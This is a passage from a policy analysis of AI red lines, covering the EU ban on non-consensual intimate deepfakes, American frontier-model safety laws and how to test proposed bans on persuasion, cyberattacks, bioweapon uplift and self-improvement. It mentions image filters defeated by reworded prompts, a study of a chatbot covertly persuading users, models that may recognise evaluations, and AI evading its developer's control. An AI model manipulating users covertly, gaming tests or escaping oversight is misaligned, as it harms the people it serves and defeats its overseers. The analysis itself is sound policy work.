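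Members of the Parliament called for a ban in January. It became part of an "omnibus" law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its obligations. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, and companies had until 2 December to make their systems comply. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

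### How the new ban works

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) starts by defining the forbidden material. For adults, the definition covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, created without their explicit consent. For children, the regulation uses the definition of abuse material in a 2011 directive, and consent is irrelevant.

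Much of the detail is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They list the intimate parts covered, including "exposed buttocks". A picture counts as realistic if the person's face, voice or body is credible, even in an implausible setting such as the moon, but a cartoon does not. The recitals also exempt virtual clothes-fitting, medical imaging and nude art that depicts no identifiable person. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, had asked for legitimate uses to be exempted in this way. The ban also does not cover someone who only brightens an existing nude photograph or changes its background.

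A provider may not put a system on the EU market in either of two situations:

1. **Intended purpose.** The provider means the system to make the forbidden material.
2. **Foreseeable output without adequate safeguards.** The forbidden material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards have to reliably prevent the output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

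The recitals count safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Examples include removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and giving victims a way to report abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so generating a nude image by accident is not a breach.

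This is a ban on behaviour for providers and on use for deployers. It expressly does not ban capability, since the recitals allow companies to develop the technical ability to make such images. Only the intended-purpose test is a red line in the strict sense. The safeguards test is a conditional limit, because a company that fails it can add better filters and resume sales. A conditional limit is probably right for a general image model, because nearly everything people do with one is harmless.

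### Applying it to three systems

The first example is a website that invites visitors to upload a photograph of any woman and see her naked. The output is realistic, and the woman is identifiable and has not consented. The site's advertising proves that this is its intended purpose, so the quality of its filters doesn't matter. The owner's best defence is to add a box that users tick to confirm that the woman agrees. But the Act requires the consent of the person in the picture, and under the recitals, a service of this kind should collect and demonstrate that consent reliably. A tick from the man who uploaded the photograph is not her consent, nor is it reliable evidence that she gave it. If the site also accepts photographs of children, it breaks the second ban, regardless of consent.

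The owner could relaunch the site as a bikini try-on service. Users often asked Grok to put a colleague in a bikini, and the ban does not cover such a picture of an adult if it reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexual activity. The drafters chose a clear limit and accepted that some humiliating pictures would remain lawful. If customers can easily get the relaunched site to remove the bikini too, the safeguards test applies.

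Suppose a company offers a general image model that blocks the word "nude" but carries out requests to make clothing transparent. The model's purpose is innocent, but after Grok, no provider can plausibly call this misuse unforeseeable. An inspector can test whether the output is reproducible by trying ten reworded requests on each of 100 photographs of consenting adult volunteers. If 600 of the 1,000 attempts produce intimate images, the output is plainly reproducible, and rewording a request is not a technical modification. A list of forbidden words is also far behind the state of the art. The company may not supply the model in the EU until it has fixed this, even if no victim has complained.

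A model with strong filters that a few users defeat is harder to judge. Suppose the company trained it to refuse, scans every picture before delivery, and suspends abusive accounts, but three attempts in 10,000 still succeed in testing. Neither the recitals' phrase, "sufficiently reduce", nor the regulation's own, "reliably prevent", sets a maximum success rate. "Sufficiently reduce" probably allows this model, but "reliably prevent" might not, because a million attempts a month would still produce 300 intimate images.

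The company's response may decide the case. If users publish a trick that works and the company blocks it within days, it has a good argument that it corrects reported misuse. If the trick still works five months later, the system arguably no longer has adequate safeguards, however good it was at launch. A professional photographer who used the trick deliberately would break the use ban, but a teenager who used it on a classmate would not, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The teenager's conduct is left to criminal law.

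### Faults in the drafting

A drafter could copy the basic structure of this ban for other harms. It flatly prohibits systems built for the harm and gives everybody else a duty to prevent it, so it covers both dedicated tools and general-purpose ones whose makers are careless. But several of the ban's faults would be worse if the harm involved a weapon.

The most obvious gap is the missing failure rate. A company can't tell from "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" how well its safeguards must work, and tying adequacy to the state of the art lets the industry influence its own standard. If every company's filters are poor, poor filters may be the best available. The requirement that safeguards demonstrably work limits this, but it appears only in a recital, as does the duty to collect real consent. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create obligations by themselves, so anything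 the ban depends on should be in the article.

The duty to correct misuse extends only to measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the recitals name open-source releases as an example. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has to watch for abuse and fix it, but one that publishes the weights for anyone to download and alter can do little afterwards, so the law requires less of it. This is fair to small developers who share their work, but it gives the lightest continuing duty to the provider whose mistakes are hardest to undo. The regulation also doesn't explain when a modification becomes "significant", so it is unclear whether removing a downloaded model's safeguards would count.

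Under the ban on child abuse material, a developer has to show that its safeguards work, but trying to defeat them may produce illegal images. The recitals count such testing as legitimate, but only where national law provides a "without right" defence. A developer's freedom to check its own compliance could therefore depend on which of 27 countries its testers are in. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would raise the same problem, so its drafters should write an exemption for authorised testers into the ban itself.

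Britain has worded its own offences differently. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them, and "purported" suggests that the offences depend on how the maker presents a tool, whether or not it works. Prosecutors would then not have to test the tool, but the offences would not cover a general model like Grok, which nobody sold as a generator of intimate images.

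### The first days of enforcement

The Commission's guidance is late again. Its consultation on draft guidelines for the new bans closes on 8 January 2027, five weeks after the bans took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the final version appears, companies with general image models have to work out for themselves what "adequate" requires.

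*The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that on the day the bans began, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop nudification apps from spreading on their platforms. Starting with the platforms is sensible, because an anonymous developer can ignore the Commission more easily than an app store can. But the ban covers supplying and using a system, and does not mention the app stores and advertisers that bring in customers.

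Grok's case will probably go to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office alone now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, and those that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. For systems built into platforms, though, the recitals make the risk assessments under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry", and X never mentioned Grok in its assessments. The Office can still investigate by itself, but it may use information gathered under the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees. The Commission opened its investigation of X under that law in January, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the result in December.

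A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Sites that advertise this service are the easiest case under the new law because the advertising shows their intended purpose. Better wording would not take them offline, which requires an authority that can find the owners or make someone else cut off their visitors and payments.

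## Setting the numbers, with American state laws as the example

The European ban on intimate deepfakes lacks a maximum failure rate. A limit on catastrophic harm needs numbers for three things: which companies the limit binds, how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and how likely that catastrophe may be before a company has to hold a model back. Three American states have now set the first two in almost identical words, but none has set a tolerable level of risk.

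California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. New York's governor signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws' shared template a de facto national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all three states.

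### Which companies and which harms

SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Companies at this level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, according to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft.

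Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, but the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Businesses that only use or build products on someone else's model have no duties under these laws.

A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

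- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

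The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat all of this almost word for word. An earlier version of the New York act, which the legislature has since replaced, set a threshold of 100 people, and that figure still appears in some sources, such as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

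### A catastrophe that the laws define but do not forbid

The three laws define a catastrophe carefully but do not prohibit a company from risking one. Instead, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how it sets its own capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before a release. The state can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit.

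Suppose tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent. If the company promised in its framework to withhold such a model, releasing it is illegal. If the company promised only to consider extra safeguards, it can decide against them after considering them, publish a summary of its test results and release the model.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that under the California law, even a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has "no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". That is slightly too strong, because a company that has promised to mitigate must do so. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can weaken the promise later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A retreat like Anthropic's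 in February 2026, when it loosened its commitment to pause, would be lawful on those terms.

Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed firmer rules. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The New York ban would have required a developer whose tests showed an unreasonable risk to delay the release and work to reduce the risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*.

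| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE as first passed (2025) | SB 53, amended RAISE and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, plus some fine-tuned versions | The same basic test, plus smaller models trained on a frontier model's output at a cost above $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers that have spent over $100 million in total on computation for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
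| Harm | "Mass casualties" or, for some causes, $500 million in damage | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Main duty | Do not release at an unreasonable risk | Do not release at an unreasonable risk | Write a plan, publish it and follow it |

Neither of the earlier bans was a red line in the strict sense, because "unreasonable" is a standard, and a company could have argued that its model's benefits made the risk reasonable. But a court could have found a release unlawful even if the company's own plan permitted it, and no court can do that under the laws that replaced the bans.

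Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He wrote that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

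Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature conceded his point in the law's findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The threshold was no better, but a mistake in it mattered less because a company wrongly covered would only have to publish some documents.

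Hochul raised a different objection, writing that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto it or to replace the whole text with California's, and the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. Some opponents worried more about the authority that the bill gave to the state's executive agencies, which the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised.

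Hochul was right that "unreasonable risk" is vague. A company that had spent a billion dollars on a model would have learned what the phrase meant only when the attorney general sued. But the legislature removed the duty, when it could have answered her by saying how much risk is unreasonable or by naming an office to decide before release. The compromise also did little to address the Reason Foundation's concern, since New York's Department of Financial Services may now make rules under the Act "as needed". The department could perhaps use those rules to spell out what an adequate plan contains, but probably not to restore a ban that the legislature repealed.

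Illinois legislators defended the lighter approach on principle. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, and said that government had responded to each "not by banning the technology" but by building safeguards, the Daily Herald reported. Air travel is an awkward example because regulators allow aircraft but forbid airlines to carry passengers in a type that has not been certified. The bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act were closer to that rule than SB 315 is.

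### Testing the numbers

A drafter can find the weak points in a definition by inventing cases that fall just outside it. Suppose a group uses expert help from a model to make a chemical agent and releases it at three railway stations over three weeks. Each attack seriously injures 40 people, 120 in total. If each attack counts as a separate incident, none meets the threshold of more than 50.

The attorney general would argue that one plot is one incident, and might win, since the laws do not define "incident". A bolder argument is that "arising from a single incident" applies only to the property damage. That reading probably fails, because the same phrase introduces the list of things the model must do, and without that list any death would count, whatever the model had done. The first version of RAISE had no single-incident wording, and 120 victims would have exceeded its threshold of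 100. SB 1047 expressly counted a "series of cyberattacks".

This gap matters more after an attack than before one. The definition concerns foreseeable risk, and a company that can foresee its model helping to injure 40 people can usually foresee it helping to injure 60. But after the attacks, the company can argue that no catastrophic risk came about. A drafter could close the gap by counting "one incident, or a series of incidents with a common plan or cause".

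The same change would help with financial losses. If a model that has escaped supervision steals $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, the loss is $1.5 billion, but it may count as 300,000 separate incidents. Excluding share prices is easier to defend, because markets overreact and recover. But it keeps a hack costing $300 million to repair below the threshold even if the victim's market value falls by $20 billion.

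The laws have a more serious gap for cyberattacks that people direct. They count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, a condition that fits the fear of runaway AI better than it fits ordinary crime. If a criminal gang closely supervises a model while it shuts down a hospital network, the attack falls outside that part of the definition, however many patients die. The older SB 1047 would have caught this case because it covered a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure.

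For weapons, the difficult term is "expert-level", which Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* calls a relatively high standard. A model that brings thousands of beginners to the level of a competent student might add more danger than one that gives an expert's answer to a few people who nearly had it already, but only the second clearly meets the standard. The exclusion for public information is also unclear. If the steps of a method are scattered across 200 published papers, the laws do not explain whether a model that assembles them has produced something "substantially similar" to what was already available.

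The definition also leaves out some categories of harm. A model could help to rig an election or run a surveillance state without killing anyone or damaging property. Casualty and damage thresholds suit countable harms, so a red line for these other harms has to describe the conduct it prohibits.

The revenue test also leaves out some companies. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on training but sold nothing yet is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The original RAISE Act would have covered it, because that version's threshold was based on spending on computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the switch to revenue reduced the number of companies with additional duties. Revenue is easy to check and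 the test spares small firms, but a company's sales last year don't reliably show how dangerous the model it is training now will be.

None of the laws includes a reason for setting the threshold for a catastrophe at 51 victims rather than 20 or 500. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and a low one adds little burden here because it only widens what a plan must cover. If crossing the threshold meant withdrawing a product, companies would dispute the exact figure.

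### Why a computation threshold drifts

Legislators use computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which are what they care about. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a company can estimate the total before training starts, but it can't test abilities until there is something to test. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to look for ones that are simple, that let developers know early whether the law covers them, and that outsiders can check.

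Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after three. After the first year, a new developer could reach the same dangerous ability without counting as a frontier developer. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and training runs grow, so the threshold also comes to cover ordinary models, as Ball warned.

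Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model may gain much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. The first version of RAISE explicitly covered expensive cases of distillation. The amended version does not, and it is unclear whether the computation used to train the large model would count towards the small one's total.

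The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a threshold ten times lower stays effective about 3.3 years longer (2^3.3 is roughly 10), and it covers many more models in the meantime.

The more useful difference is that the European number is only a presumption. A provider above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, the Commission can designate a model below it, and the Commission can change the number without a new Act. In the American laws, 10^26 operations is part of the definition, so a model below that number is not a frontier model. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the figure from 2027, and an early draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power.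 Under the final SB 53, the Department of Technology makes its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on them.

Newsom's criticism is therefore a good reason not to let a computation threshold decide what a company may release, but a weaker reason not to use one at all. Drafters can use computation to decide who must test their models, and apply the prohibition to any model that turns out to have the dangerous ability, whatever its size.

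### How much risk to tolerate

The missing number is a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that the law accepts. Every law that permits a dangerous activity has one, even if nobody writes it down. Laws that use words like "material" and "unreasonable" instead of a number leave people to argue later about what the tolerance is.

Regulators in other industries have published figures for how likely a severe accident may be. American and European guidance on certifying airliners accepts a failure that would destroy the aircraft only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or lower. Regulators derived that figure from a goal of one serious accident caused by system failure per ten million flight hours, divided equally among the roughly 100 ways they assumed an aircraft could fail catastrophically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of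 one in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to the reactor core. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 per year. That death toll is close to what the American state laws count as a catastrophe.

An AI law can't simply copy these figures, partly because the harm might be much larger. A one-in-10,000 chance of 51 injuries is a modest risk for a big industry. The same chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths a year from one company. The tolerated probability should fall as the number of victims rises, which a single threshold of "more than 50" does not allow for.

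The total risk also depends on the number of companies. Suppose the law allows each of five developers a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years, or 50 developer-years, is 1 − 0.9999^50, which is about 0.5%. With twenty developers, it would be about 2%.

A government that wanted to keep the total ten-year risk from five developers to one in 1,000 would have to allow each of them only about one in 50,000 a year. If a sixth company arrived, the government would have to cut everyone's share, refuse the newcomer or accept more risk. Aviation regulators had to divide risk in a similar way among the parts of one aircraft, but AI developers are competitors, and each would lobby for a bigger share.

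### Why nobody can yet measure the probability

A limit of one in 10,000 is useful only if somebody can tell whether a company meets it, and experience alone is not enough to tell. Under a standard statistical rule, if an event has not happened in n years, one can be 95% confident that its yearly probability is below about 3/n. To show a probability below one in 10,000, five developers would need 6,000 years, or 30,000 developer-years, without a catastrophe.

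Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty and got around it by breaking the accident into parts. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. An engineer starts with the accident and works back through the combinations of faults that could lead to it. If cooling stops only when two pumps both fail, and each independently fails one time in 100, the chance of losing cooling is one in 10,000. Engineers can make this estimate without waiting for a meltdown because pumps fail often enough for them to measure the failure rate.

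Researchers are trying to do the same for AI. In one method that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts divide an attack into steps, ask experts how likely each is to succeed with and without a model's help, and combine the answers by simulation. A simplified version for a biological attack might look like this:

| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| A capable group tries within the year | 10% |
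| It gets the materials | 20% |
| It makes a working agent | 10% |
| It releases the agent effectively | 25% |

Multiplying the four gives 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is five times a limit of one in 10,000. But if the experts are wrong by a factor of three at each step, always in the same direction, the true figure could be as high as one in 25 or as low as one in 162,000. The company's expert could then honestly testify that the model is well within the limit, and the regulator's expert could honestly testify that it is hundreds of times over.

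Better tests of models would narrow only part of this range. A benchmark can show that a model is able to plan a step, but not how many people will try it or how well their targets will defend themselves. Jackson and colleagues also report doubts about the tests themselves, because developers may game them and a model may recognise that it is being evaluated. As attackers build AI into everything they do, analysts also lose the record of how often people succeed without it, which they need for comparison. The steps are not independent either, since a model that helps with one probably helps with the others, and ten such quantities have 45 pairs that might be linked.

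The larger problem is that a fault tree covers only the failures somebody thought of, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might fail. Some of those failures also hide the error.

For now, if a statute capped the probability of catastrophe, companies would mostly choose favourable assumptions and confidently report that they comply. A tolerable probability is still worth stating as a target for the regulator, because it shows how strict the rest of the law should be. If the public will accept a one in 50,000 chance of catastrophe per company, a safeguard that fails once in 100 serious attempts is inadequate unless such attempts are extremely rare. The prohibition itself should depend on something an inspector can observe today, such as the result of an uplift study with novices.

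## Checking a proposed line against the evidence, and revising it

An inspector can observe the result of an uplift study, but the study may measure the wrong thing. Drafters must write a prohibition before anyone has seen the harm, so they can only guess which measurable sign will come before the harm.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about a red line for AI systems that do AI research in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The fear is that each generation of such systems would design a better one, faster than people could follow. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided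 on whether red lines would help.

The researchers' expectations depended a good deal on their employer. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could remove. Both groups have reasons to lean as they do. Companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress, and academics told the interviewers that their profession rewards criticism and that its members remember decades of failed predictions. The company researchers' expectations have held up better so far, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

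The sample is small and not random, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is looser than a ban. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what objections researchers have than of how many researchers hold them.

The most important objection is that red lines are hard to specify. A forecasting researcher told the interviewers that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. Suppose a law forbids any model that scores above 90% on a set of machine-learning tasks. An inspector can check the score, but a model that scores 91% might still need people to choose its experiments, while one that scores 89% might run a research programme alone. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would cover the second model, but its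 wording wouldn't settle whether an AI that makes its own software run slightly faster counts.

Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a line might be drawn too late to be useful, while one researcher expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" once models had passed it without harm. Five participants clearly preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to fixed thresholds.

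How serious these problems are for a red line depends on the harm it covers, and drafters can assess this by checking the proposed line against existing research. The example lines in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* are useful test cases, although the campaign offers them only as illustrations.

### Persuasion

One of the examples would ban deploying AI systems whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and that people use "to manipulate large populations simultaneously".

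AI already meets the first condition, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text chats, and measured how far each chat moved the other person's agreement on a 100-point scale. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

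The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Even "exceed human expert levels" is therefore open to argument, because a developer could reply that its model is faster than a champion debater but no more persuasive. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

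In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to the second condition. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although there was a small detectable shift on a three-question scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

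The covert version had few chances to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to recommend it. A determined company might persuade more users, since the researchers gave the model only mild instructions and did not train it to persuade. But arguing harder would also make the effort easier to detect.

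AI has therefore crossed the capability half of this line, but the wording doesn't settle whether it has crossed the whole line. "Manipulate" could mean an attempt or a result. If an attempt is enough, the experiment may have crossed the line, because its chatbot was covertly trying to influence more than a thousand people at once. If the line requires a result, an effect of one percentage point hardly seems enough, though it could decide a close election. A drafter would do better to ban the concealment and leave out the comparison with experts, whom ordinary chatbots already outperform.

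### Cyberattacks

The cyber example would ban the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. It lists three abilities as a minimum, including finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles".

AI finds flaws faster than people repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers. Attackers do not seem to have gained as much. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025.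 The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, though the number of exploited flaws still roughly doubled.

Discovery has outpaced patching, but the example also requires exploitation to outpace patching. These counts don't show whether attackers exploited each flaw before maintainers patched it, so we can't tell whether this line, as worded, has been crossed either.

Better statistics would not fix the proposed line, because the speed of patching depends on the people who maintain the software, many of them volunteers. The same model could be lawful one year and unlawful the next if maintainers fell behind, and its developer could not know this in advance. A usable line would test the model alone, for example by checking whether it can, without help, break into a fixed set of fully updated replica systems.

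"Uncontrolled" also needs a definition. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, but every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use a security product powered by the model. It is unclear from the example whether this arrangement counts as control.

### Biological weapons

The weapons example would ban deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". It sets no minimum amount of help, so a system that saved a weapons chemist a few hours of library research would arguably be illegal.

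*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public test of how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

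Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

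Models have improved since then. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's tests, records that Claude Mythos Preview probably reached CB-1. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". According to an outside review by MCNAIR, the verdict on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, whose judgment, ideas and technical guidance fell short.

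If the weapons line is read literally, developers have already crossed it, since Anthropic sells models that it believes could help with known weapons. Anthropic would answer that its safeguards stop the models from giving that help. That answer is fair, because the campaign classes this line as a ban on behaviour. But compliance then depends on how often the safeguards fail, and the example sets no maximum failure rate.

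A version that someone could decide might read:

> A developer may not put a model on general release until an independent trial shows that the model, without its safeguards, less than doubles the share of novices who complete a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks.

"Shown" would mean that the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups lies below two. In the 2025 trial, the ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval extends above two because the trial was too small to measure such a rare success precisely, so the models would have failed even though the people using them did slightly worse than the others.

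The drafter can fix this by choosing easier tasks. If the same share p of novices succeed with and without the model, each group needs about 33 × (1 − p)/p people for a harmless model to have an 80% chance of passing. When 6% succeed, that is about 520 people per group. When 30% succeed, it is 77, almost the size of the groups in 2025. But success at an easier task is weaker evidence that somebody could make a weapon, which is the specification problem again, so the drafter has to decide how much relevance to give up for a trial that can produce an answer.

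### Self-improvement

The last example would ban AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, including code for training the next models, so the effect of this line depends almost entirely on the phrase "without explicit human authorization".

A company could satisfy them with a single approval. If a manager approves a programme in which AI agents design, train and test their successors for a year, everything the agents do has explicit human authorisation. The line would then prohibit only a system that improves itself without the company's approval. That is worth forbidding, but it is a small part of what the interviewed researchers feared. In 17 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, researchers worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand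 or control it, which could happen even if the company had authorised every step.

On this reading, the labs have not crossed the line and would find it hard to cross by accident. A stricter reading would ban any system able to improve itself without permission, even if it never does. That might cover any good coding agent with access to its own training software.

Anthropic's own threshold is closer to the feared outcome. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated their progress. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. It also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of research because of AI, according to the security company NeuralTrust. A doubling is a less precise measure than it sounds, because attributing it to AI requires an estimate of how fast the research would have gone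 without AI, and at present the company makes that estimate itself.

A drafter could keep the campaign's wording and define authorisation more tightly. A named person would have to approve each large training run separately, after reading a description of what the AI systems had changed since the last one. This would make people look at the changes before each run, but it wouldn't limit how fast models improve.

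### Lines based on a model's priorities

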